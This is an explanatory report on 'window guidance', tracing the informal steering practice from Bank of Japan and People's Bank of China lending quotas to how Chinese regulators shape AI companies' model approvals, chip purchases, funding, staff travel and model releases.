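# Window guidance: how Chinese regulators steer AI companies informally

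## What window guidance is and how it worked in Japanese and Chinese banking

Window guidance (窗口指导) is an unpublished instruction that a regulator gives to particular firms it supervises. An official calls the firm in, phones it or sends it a notice to explain what the agency would like done, without issuing a rule. The Bank of Japan developed the method in the 1950s to limit bank lending. China's central bank adopted it in the late 1990s, and other Chinese financial regulators followed. Chinese agencies now steer AI companies in much the same way.

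Three agencies matter most for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services. It has led the regulation of generative AI and of algorithms more broadly, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state planning agency. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) oversees export controls.

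### The definition and its neighbours

Window guidance is an unpublished instruction from a regulator to particular firms, and it may differ from one firm to the next. Compliance is formally voluntary, since no law requires it, but the regulator has other powers over the same firm, such as control of its licences or its credit, which it can use if the firm declines. Legally, window guidance is a form of administrative guidance (行政指导; in Japanese *gyōsei shidō*), the category for official advice or requests that are not formally binding. Japan put administrative guidance under a statute only in 1993. Rhodes and Yoshino (2007), in *Japan's Monetary Policy Transition, 1955-2005*, remark that economists often assume such directives are ineffective because compliance is supposedly voluntary. They reply that institutions in Japan often supplied the incentive to comply.

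Unlike window guidance, a published rule binds every firm in its scope, and anyone can read it. The main Chinese example for AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, has translated the text, including the clause that lets the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

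In a regulatory summons (约谈, *yuetan*), an agency calls a firm to a meeting to warn it or demand corrections. To the firm, this may feel much like window guidance, but published rules provide for summonses and agencies often announce them. When four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and other executives of the payments company Ant Group on 2 November 2020, they published a notice the same day.

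In an open consultation, the regulator publishes its draft and invites objections. The CAC did this with the Interim Measures in April 2023. It released the draft alone, but other ministries had joined by the final version, which was narrower in scope, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. The NDRC was one of those ministries, according to the law firm White & Case's guide, *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*.

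### The Bank of Japan's lending quotas

The Bank of Japan turned to guidance because changing its official discount rate, the rate at which it lent to commercial banks, did little to restrain them. Regulation tied bank deposit and loan rates to the discount rate, and during the years of rapid growth firms wanted more credit than was available. So in 1957, according to Amamiya (2019), in *Japan's Experience and Its Implications for China*, the Bank began to set the amount by which each bank could increase its loans. Masayoshi Amamiya, a deputy governor of the Bank in 2019, had worked on the guidance in the late 1980s. Rhodes and Yoshino explain that the "window" is the lending window at the major commercial banks, not the discount window at the central bank.

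Each quarter, the Bank of Japan collected figures from its client banks on their loans and borrowing, according to *Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending* (Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton, 1993). It used these figures to work out how much each bank's lending could grow in the next quarter. Bank of Japan officials then told each bank's officials their quota at regular meetings, according to *From Window Guidance to Interbank Rates* (Angrick and Yoshino, 2018). The Bank of Japan could tell from the banks' reports of their actual lending whether they had kept to their quotas.

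Economists usually express the quota as a change from the year before:

*guidance = (permitted new lending this quarter − actual new lending in the same quarter last year) ÷ actual new lending in the same quarter last year*

Here "new lending" means the net increase in a bank's loans. Consider a hypothetical bank with ¥10,000 billion of loans outstanding, whose loans grew by ¥200 billion in the same quarter last year. If the Bank of Japan sets the guidance at minus 10 per cent to restrain lending, the bank may add ¥180 billion this quarter, bringing its loans to ¥10,180 billion. If it adds ¥198 billion, it exceeds its allotment by 10 per cent, although its total loans are less than 0.2 per cent above the target. Even under this restraint, four quarters at ¥180 billion would increase the bank's loans by 7.2 per cent in a year.

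The bank faced no legal penalty for the extra ¥18 billion. But the central bank could cut its later quotas or deal with it on worse terms. The large "city banks", the main targets of the guidance, were vulnerable to both because they were short of funds and relied on borrowing from the Bank of Japan, which lent below the market rate and rationed its loans. The Ministry of Finance, to which the Bank was then subordinate, also had to approve new branches. Rhodes and Yoshino add that bigger banks received bigger allotments, so a bank that fell behind its rivals in one quarter could expect smaller allotments in later ones.

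The Bank tightened and loosened the system over the years. In early 1973 it extended the guidance to almost all its client institutions, including the larger foreign banks, and used it to restrain loans to trading companies in particular. From July 1977 it essentially accepted the banks' own lending plans but kept the system in place, and in 1979 it returned to strict limits.

### Did the quotas control lending?

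The Japanese case is unusually easy to test because the Japanese Bankers Association's magazine *Kin'yū* and the newspaper *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* printed the quotas. Angrick and Yoshino copied out the figures for 1973 to 1991 by hand. The guidance was "unpublished" only in the sense that the Bank of Japan issued no rule.

City banks followed the guidance closely. Rhodes and Yoshino found that the city banks' loans stayed within one per cent of the Bank's growth target in all but one quarter from 1964, when their data start, to 1970. Their earlier test, published in 1999, found near-perfect compliance, with signs of weakening in the programme's last years. Other types of bank had looser quotas, or none for long periods, and followed their quotas less closely.

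The economist Akiyoshi Horiuchi argued in the late 1970s that window guidance did not reduce total lending in the economy, even if the city banks obeyed it. He reasoned that if the guidance bound only the city banks, they would lend less and so need to borrow less from other banks overnight, which would lower the overnight rate. Regional banks, which had been lending their spare money in that market, would then earn less there and make more loans to firms instead, until they had replaced everything the city banks cut.

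Horiuchi's critics disputed the last step of his argument. One objection was that a lower overnight rate also makes it cheaper for banks to hold idle reserves, so they don't lend some of the money. Another was that the Bank of Japan itself supplied less credit when the overnight rate fell, which left the regional banks with less to lend.

The data mostly support the critics, at least for the decades when firms had few other places to borrow. The 1999 test rejected the idea that other lenders made up the difference, most clearly for the early period. Hoshi and colleagues did find some substitution during the squeeze of 1979–80, when insurance companies, which the guidance did not cover, increased their lending while the banks' loan growth slowed. Yet investment in equipment and inventories still responded to monetary policy, and they attribute part of that response to the guidance. Firms in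 a *keiretsu*, a group of companies tied to a bank or insurer, also invested more during the squeeze than comparable firms outside one. This study is weaker evidence than the quota studies because Hoshi and colleagues had no long series of quotas for their economy-wide estimates and inferred the tightness of guidance from the mix of lenders.

Angrick and Yoshino used statistical models to trace how bank credit responded over time to a change in each policy tool in Japan (1973–1991) and China (2000–2017). In both countries, window guidance was powerful at first but weakened later, while the interbank interest rate gained influence, more so in China. The journal version, Angrick and Yoshino (2020), reports the same decline of quantity controls.

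### How liberalisation opened other channels

A quota on bank loans controls total credit only while companies borrow mainly from banks. In 1970, according to Hoshi and colleagues, banks and insurance companies held 97 per cent of Japanese corporate debt. Most companies, even large listed ones, could not in practice issue bonds. The Ministry of Finance relaxed the restrictions on bond issues in the mid-1980s, and by 1990 the share held by banks and insurers had fallen to 60 per cent. Lending by non-bank finance companies also grew quickly, as did loans in foreign currency and in yen raised abroad. Rhodes and Yoshino write that banks set up housing-loan companies, the *jusen*, partly to get around the guidance.

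Liberalisation also weakened the threat behind the quotas. Once the Ministry of Finance had eased its limits on branches and cash machines, it had less to withhold from a bank that ignored informal advice. This seems to deserve as much attention as the new sources of credit, because it concerns the fourth feature of window guidance, which makes a voluntary request hard to refuse.

Accounts differ on how hard the Bank pressed banks to limit lending in the late 1980s. Hoshi and colleagues write that between 1982 and 1989 it accepted the banks' lending plans completely. Amamiya recalls calls for restraint that grew stronger through 1987 and 1988. Both can be right if the Bank called for restraint but still approved the lending plans, and some of Amamiya's recollections suggest this. Banks used up every allotment and treated it as approval to lend. Officials tried to tell sound loans from speculative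 ones but could not examine each loan. Amamiya concludes that the guidance failed to curb credit and even contributed, to some extent, to the bubble in land and share prices. The low discount rate made matters worse, and Amamiya thinks raising it would have worked better.

The Bank did tighten in the end. For seven quarters from the third quarter of 1989 it set limits below the previous year's lending, and in the last quarter of 1990 it cut the city banks' net new lending by more than 30 per cent from a year earlier. In June 1991 it announced that it would stop using window guidance. (Rhodes and Yoshino date the formal end to 1990.)

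### The People's Bank of China

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, began using window guidance while phasing out the planned economy's direct credit controls, which it ended in 1998. The process resembles Japan's. Angrick and Yoshino report that the central bank sets lending quotas and communicates them to commercial banks at meetings at least once a month, mainly targeting the four giant state-owned banks. The China Banking Regulatory Commission, then the banking regulator, took part when credit risk or the pace of lending was at issue.

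The pressure behind the quotas is stronger in China than it was in Japan. China's central bank can punish a disobedient bank by requiring penalty deposits or imposing unwelcome transactions on it. The central bank's governor also outranks the heads of the commercial banks in the political hierarchy, and the central bank and the banking regulator can together influence senior appointments at those banks. Chinese executives who ignore a quota may therefore risk their careers, in addition to the funding and growth that Japanese banks put at risk.

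Chinese authorities have used window guidance both to slow credit and to direct it. They tightened it from the middle of 2009, after a surge in growth and property prices, and loan growth slowed, according to *Effectiveness of Window Guidance and Financial Environment*, a Bank of Japan review by Fukumoto, Higashi and colleagues (2010). Fukumoto and colleagues doubted that the success would last, suggesting that the guidance may have worked because Chinese borrowers did not yet have the other funding channels that had opened in Japan. At other times officials have capped property loans or asked for more lending to small firms. In January 2022, during the property slump, Bloomberg reported that China was urging banks to lend more.

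The best-documented campaign concerned the environment. For *Out of the window?*, Dikau and Volz (2021) read the central bank's quarterly reports from 2001 to 2020 and the banking regulator's annual reports from 2006 to 2016, and checked their reading in interviews with thirteen officials and market experts. The regulator's guidance included green targets from at least 2006, and the central bank's from 2007. They asked banks to lend less to polluting industries, more to clean ones, or both. The two authorities stopped discouraging loans to polluters in 2014, and the central bank removed green finance from its list of priorities at the start of 2019. By then formal policy had replaced much of the guidance, notably through green finance guidelines that seven agencies issued in 2016. Dikau and Volz do not claim that the guidance changed how much banks lent to either kind of firm, since their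 sources show only how the authorities described their requests.

That limit applies to most research on the Chinese version. The central bank's reports describe its guidance in words, and its regional branches post some notices and meeting dates, but researchers have no series of quotas like the Japanese one. Angrick and Yoshino therefore scored each report from minus 2 (strong discouragement of lending) to plus 2 (strong encouragement), and separately used software to count positive and negative words. Their finding that guidance lost force in China rests on these proxies, which they say are less precise than the Japanese data.

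Even so, the decline fits what was happening to Chinese credit. Non-bank lending, often called shadow banking, had surged by the time Amamiya spoke in Beijing in 2019, and companies were raising more money through bonds, some of them issued by subsidiaries abroad. Amamiya warned that these channels could weaken quantity controls, as they had in Japan. By then China's central bank had made its loan guidance part of a wider scheme, the Macro-Prudential Assessment, which also reviews other aspects of a bank, including its capital and liquidity. It continued to steer banks informally, and in June 2025 the investment bank Nomura (2025) described window guidance on the major banks' deposit rates as still crucial to monetary policy.

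### From banks to AI companies

The practice and the term both spread to the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which oversees the stock market. For years after 2014, the commission held the price of most new share issues to about 23 times earnings without writing that figure into a rule, and bankers called this window guidance.

In February 2023, before even a draft of the Interim Measures existed, Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese authorities had instructed Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. It is harder to date when the term "window guidance" was first applied to AI. The Nikkei headline used the verb "tells", and most journalists and analysts have described later cases as "guidance", "notices" or "instructions", using the banking term only occasionally. Calling one of these cases window guidance usually means classifying it after the fact, by checking whether it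 has the four features.

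## How unpublished requirements shape the approval of AI models

Under the Interim Measures, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to go through the CAC. The agency then tells the company what it expects, and much of this does not appear in the Measures.

### What the published rules require

Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, in AGORA's English text) is a single sentence. It requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions". They must also file their algorithms under an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022.

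That earlier regulation, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), sets out a light procedure. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider reports its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. Officials then have 30 working days to decide. If the papers are complete, they must grant the filing and publish a number. If the papers are incomplete, they must refuse and explain why, and the article on refusals gives no other ground. A provider that does not file risks a warning, and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. As written, the regulation would let a company launch a chatbot and file two weeks later.

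The security assessment is much vaguer. In August 2023, a week after the Interim Measures took effect, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, noted in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that no detailed rules yet existed for assessing generative AI. They took the phrase "relevant state provisions" as a sign that the assessment could go beyond the CAC's 2018 regulation on online services. In practice, assessments already covered a company's staffing, internal rules, data security and content review. The police and the industry ministry ran their own assessments, and it was unclear whether the three would merge. Even the simple algorithm filing usually took two to three months, because officials often asked for corrections.

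Companies also could not be sure whether they had to file, because the Interim Measures do not define "public opinion properties". 解 and 赵 advised clients to read the phrase broadly. It could cover a product sold only to businesses if one of them made it available to the public, and even a trial version with enough users.

### A second filing for large models

By 2024, Chinese lawyers were describing two filings, although Article 17 mentions only one. The most detailed account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by a pseudonymous contributor, Bit Wise. Bit Wise read official documents and Chinese legal commentary, then interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 who had guided AI companies through the process. Each lawyer had first-hand knowledge, but mainly from their own clients, and they sometimes contradicted one another.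 They agreed that the procedure kept changing.

According to Bit Wise, the algorithm filing under the 2022 regulation is largely a formality. For public-facing generative AI, the CAC then expects a "large-model filing", which is much harder because officials test the model itself. The CAC did not use that name. The only hint of a separate procedure in its announcements was that provincial offices announced the filed models and the central CAC compiled them in a separate notice, not on the website that lists filed algorithms. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer said.

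The large-model filing seems to have grown out of the security assessment. In the summer of 2023 some lawyers called it "security assessment 2.0", because officials were falling back on an older assessment for new technologies, in which the police also took part. After the final Interim Measures were published, lawyers switched to the new name and the CAC took sole charge. The law firm Haldanes described a "dual-track filing system" in 2024, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still tell companies to file traditional algorithms with the central CAC and generative AI with its provincial office.

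### From first contact to launch

The Guangzhou government has since issued an undated guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which lists six steps for a large model in order. Comparing the guide with the lawyers' accounts shows which parts of the process come from the national rules and which come from practice.

The company first notifies the provincial CAC office and obtains the filing form. Neither the Interim Measures nor the 2022 regulation mentions this step. The guide gives a telephone number for enquiries and asks callers to identify the company that will file. Beijing also offers "one-on-one" guidance. At a press conference in February 2026, officials said this guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two and helped 54 large models through the process, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The content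 of these conversations is private. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that companies start the process, while others said the CAC always asks for it after the algorithm filing. In Guangzhou's version, the company starts it.

To apply for approval, a company prepares a security assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Only the assessment has a clear basis in Article 17. The keyword list and test questions became requirements first in practice and later through technical standards. Guangzhou also tells companies to follow the regulator's "evaluation points" (评估要点) but doesn't list them.

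**Test accounts.** The company then gives officials two kinds of account, one with its added content filters and one without. A chatbot may look safe only because a filter catches what the model writes, so the unfiltered account lets officials check the model itself. Published rules partly support this step. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. The 2022 regulation also allows the authorities to assess algorithms and set deadlines for corrections. But neither provision requires a company to wait for the result before it launches.

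**Testing and retuning.** If the provincial office is dissatisfied, the company revises its papers or adjusts the model in response to the feedback, then submits again. Bit Wise heard of several rounds of fine-tuning (further training to change a model's answers) before the CAC was satisfied. No official source described the tests, but all the insiders agreed that politically and legally sensitive content came first. Some lawyers believed that the CAC had outsourced the testing to agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify. Some said that provincial offices tested models themselves, while others said that they only forwarded the papers. Guangzhou's guide describes provincial tests, but practice may differ elsewhere.

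The feedback at this stage has most of the features of window guidance, but it is less voluntary than the guidance Japanese banks received. A bank that exceeded its quota had already made the loans, but an AI company that rejects the feedback does not get a filing number and cannot properly launch without one.

**Central review.** After the provincial regulator approves the filing, the central CAC reviews the papers again and conducts its own technical review. If the model passes, it receives a filing number. Otherwise, the developer must file again. Guangzhou sets no deadline for either review, and the 30-working-day limit in the 2022 regulation was written for complete papers and does not account for repeated retuning. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really "fail", since it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time,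 and Bit Wise suggested that some might launch abroad while they waited.

Outsiders cannot see the loop, because the government publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. The CAC had not necessarily blocked the rest. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, for example, and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

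The lawyers described continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, similar to its dealings with social media platforms. Published rules cover part of this contact, requiring providers to stop illegal output, retrain the model to correct it, report the matter, and update their filing when the details change. The CAC also runs public campaigns. In July 2026 it reported action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first stage of one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Routine requests to individual providers leave no such public record.

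### Filing or licence?

A filing only informs the government, while a licence lets it decide who may operate. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, argues that regulators began to treat the filing procedure "more like a licensing regime" in 2023. They withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security, which they at first judged through informal discussions with each company.

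Bit Wise contrasted this with a passage by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. The two accounts are closer than this contrast suggests, because Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* also calls the original procedure a "licensing requirement" and says it became less stringent from late 2023. The evidence for that change comes from interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023.

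Later evidence supports Sheehan's view that the CAC still decides before launch. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed four to six months after Zhang's interviews still described testing and retuning. Guangzhou's guide has two levels of review, and a model can fail either. In November 2025 the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) announced that a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant had passed review by several national authorities, and described it as "approved for operation". The English wording may be a translator's choice, but the order of events also supports Sheehan, since the city recommended the model and national authorities then reviewed it. Zhang's interviewees may have been describing the provincial stage, which companies deal with first, or an early form of the lighter route for applications that use somebody else's model.

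The evidence on leniency favors Zhang's view, although regulators can still refuse approval. Eleven companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, had approval about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, and more than 40 models and applications had it by January 2024. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost to companies. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said the agency was struggling with the number of applications and was considering thorough checks only for riskier models. Beijing's shorter waiting time fits the same trend.

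Distributors may enforce approval too. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, telling developers that they lacked the required permits. Zhang identifies the store as Apple's and writes that Apple was acting on an order. 解 and 赵 quote the notice to developers, which refers to tighter government regulation and the store's own review of the apps, but not to an order. The required permits also included one from the industry ministry, so the case is only indirect evidence about the CAC's filing.

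Legally, the procedure is still a filing. Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals separately with services that need an administrative permit under other legislation, which suggests that the drafters did not regard the Article 17 filing as a permit. "De facto licensing" seems the fairest description for public-facing models. It would be wrong for AI development as a whole, because the Interim Measures exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public.

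### Putting the practice in writing

The regulators published some of their expectations. In October 2023 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released a draft of the tests that a model should pass before filing. Sheehan reports two of the thresholds: less than 4 per cent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 per cent of the model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive prompts a model could refuse to answer, so a developer could not pass by having the model refuse all of them.

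The committee issued the final version, TC260-003, in February 2024. Under it, assessors check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. They also test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must pass. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025.

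Both documents are public and formally voluntary, but they have force because the CAC controls the filing. They help developers, who can now run the tests before approaching an official. Officials still have discretion, because someone has to judge whether an answer about politics is acceptable, and a model that scores 95 per cent on the developer's questions might do worse on the regulator's. Zhang criticises the draft for concentrating on content and neglecting other dangers of generative AI.

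Procedural guides have made other expectations public. The CAC posted a user manual for the older algorithm filing that listed requirements beyond those in the 2022 regulation, including a list of training datasets and whether the input data contained biometric or identity information. Guangzhou's guide does the same for large models. It also explains registration (登记), the lighter route for public applications that directly call a model someone else has filed. Companies that register do not submit a security assessment report, but the guide still lists test accounts and most of the other documents.

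The boundary between full filing and registration is not obvious. Using another company's model evidently does not always qualify a product for registration. The Mercedes-Benz assistant, for example, uses Douyin's Skylark model but went through the full filing.

Lawyers now describe the practice as if it were the written rule. In April 2026, three lawyers at Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, summarised the duty under the Interim Measures as a security assessment plus "filing or registration" of the generative AI service, although Article 17 itself mentions only the filing of algorithms. A newer regulation, in force since July 2026, is more explicit. It requires providers of chatbots that offer lasting emotional companionship to carry out a security assessment at launch and again in listed circumstances, such as when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000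 monthly active ones, and to send the report to the provincial CAC office.

### What the official count leaves out

The CAC had announced 190 filed models by August 2024 and 302 by the end of that year. By the end of 2025 the total was 748, with a further 435 applications registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more filed services in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports another 72 in March and April. Adding the new entries to the 2025 totals gives 868 filed services and 530 registered applications by the end of April 2026. In July the CAC announced that seven services that run on mobile phones had also completed filing.

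Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 per cent of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

These announcements cover only successful applications. The CAC does not publish how many companies applied, how many gave up or how long the others waited. It also does not publish the questions its testers ask or the changes they request from each developer. The official figures therefore do not show whether the rise from 302 to 748 filed services in one year reflects easier approval, better-prepared applicants or more applications.

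## How regulators steer chips, capital, staff and model releases

Chinese officials have tried to influence which chips AI companies buy, whose money they take, where their staff travel and what they release abroad. They have often done this before any published rule covered the subject, whereas companies seeking approval for a model know that a filing rule exists. Most of what outsiders know about this steering comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

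In an early case, in February 2023, regulators told Tencent and Ant Group not to provide access to ChatGPT, directly or through third parties, according to Nikkei Asia's sources, who had direct knowledge of the matter. The sources said companies would also have to report to regulators before launching similar services. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but small developers had been reselling access through mini-programs inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Tencent suspended several of the mini-programs.

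No agency announced the instruction, but both parts of it later had counterparts in public rules, one in the Interim Measures' clause on blocking foreign services and the other in the filing procedure. This makes the Nikkei report more believable, although it doesn't confirm what officials told the two companies.

### Nvidia's chips

The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. The US government effectively banned its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and announced the meeting. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

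Over several weeks in summer 2025, Chinese authorities quietly sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using Nvidia's H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

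Bloomberg also reported that in some of the notices, officials asked companies why they were buying the H20 instead of a local alternative, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. A company could in principle answer and keep buying, so for ordinary commercial use the notices were closer to a demand for reasons than to a ban. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that large purchases had not materialised and blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition in China, so the guidance was at most one cause of the weak sales.

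The next reported instruction, in September 2025, was blunter. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had already begun tests with server suppliers. The CAC did not announce the order. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed.

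In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip much more powerful than the H20. The Information reported in early January 2026 that Beijing had asked some technology companies to pause their orders while it decided whether to allow the chip, and on what terms. About a week later, Reuters reported that customs authorities had told clearance agents that the H200 could not enter the country. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of imports. The January guidance seems to have been a temporary hold, which officials could lift for particular buyers without repealing anything.

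Chinese companies plan to spend less on Nvidia chips, but the latest reporting attributes this to US rules. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, most of them in Southeast Asia. As a result, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story. Tencent may move as much as half of its budget, and the companies are waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rules.

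According to the same story, Tencent had originally planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, more than a year after officials began discouraging purchases, which suggests that the earlier guidance had limited reach. Renting chips abroad had become a crucial workaround for Chinese developers, and the reported notices concerned chips bought for use in China. AsiaOne reports that domestic chipmakers cannot meet demand, so a company told to buy Chinese chips may be unable to.

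### American capital

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other regulators had told several private technology companies to reject American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but its summary named StepFun and Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, as two of the start-ups that received the guidance.

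Unlike the companies told to turn down new funding, ByteDance was reportedly asked not to allow secondary share sales to American investors without clearance. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells to a new one and the company raises no money, so the reported guidance concerned who could own ByteDance's shares.

The NDRC denied at least a version of the story. At a press briefing on 22 May, a journalist asked whether Beijing planned to have Chinese companies refuse American capital. The agency's spokesperson, Li Chao, answered, "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," Reuters reported. Li added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and not harm national security or interests.

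Li's answer and Bloomberg's report could both be literally true. Bloomberg reported that certain companies needed approval before taking American money, whereas Li denied that companies had to refuse foreign money altogether. Guidance is also formally voluntary, so an agency can say it never "required" something it only urged. But the wording of one sentence can't establish that the guidance existed. Bloomberg's sources may have overstated what officials told the companies, so anyone who cites the report should include the denial.

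In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. This was a formal decision about one named deal. Reuters took Li's remarks as part of an effort to manage the fallout from the order, which had alarmed start-ups and foreign businesses. The case also shows why a regulator might prefer to speak to companies early. If a start-up quietly declines an investor, no one has to go through the public and expensive process of undoing a completed acquisition.

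Published rules followed in early June, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times. They tightened control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. The authorities had also begun investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Yet one source said that officials at meetings around the same time were still raising possible new measures on who could fund domestic AI start-ups. If so, they evidently did not think the existing rules settled who could fund these companies, a question on which the NDRC had reportedly been giving guidance.

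### Travel by founders and researchers

China has long restricted foreign travel by people in sensitive posts, such as nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were also advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States.

By May 2026, the reported limits were stricter. Leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). In late September, Bloomberg reported that government departments had begun telling well-known founders and the heads of important AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for a short holiday.

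Authorities notified individuals directly, but 吳 names no agency, only "government departments". People familiar with the matter said the list of those affected would grow. In *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令*, a separate account of the Bloomberg story, 黃 (2026) noted that the measure was not a blanket ban on leaving and that it was unclear whether every restricted employee's family faced the same terms.

A published regulation now overlaps with some of this informal guidance. In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, released new exit and entry rules that took effect on 15 September. The rules allow the authorities to stop citizens who violate rules on technology imports and exports from leaving the country, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The authorities may also bar people who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving again for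 six months to three years after they return.

吳 treats the regulation as the legal basis for the wider travel limits. That seems doubtful for families, because 黃 describes the relevant clause as applying to people who have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. An engineer's spouse does not break those rules by wanting to go on holiday. The regulation may still strengthen the officials' position, because its terms are broad. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses these powers only once there are cases.

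### Overseas access and open weights

Reports about model releases are easy to misread because officials have been privately consulting companies about future rules as well as telling them what to do now.

The mid-2026 meetings were consultations, as far as anyone has reported. For about a month before early July, MOFCOM led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. NDRC officials also attended. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, The Straits Times reported. Two said the limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones. One source said officials had discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

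None of the three described an order to withhold a model. The scope was still under discussion, the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. Neither the two ministries nor the companies responded to Reuters. A company whose regulator discusses possible limits with it might well delay a release, but it would be acting on its own guess about what officials wanted.

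Legal scholars were discussing the same problem in public. In May the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, at which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, set out the scheme:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to complete a filing.
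- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled scope.

This was one professor's proposal at an event that a court had convened. It was neither a ruling nor an instruction to anyone.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 soon afterwards, on 16 July, and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to release such a capable model openly. The upload shows that no restriction had stopped this release, but not whether Moonshot had spoken to officials first. Press reports do not name Moonshot among the companies at MOFCOM's meetings.

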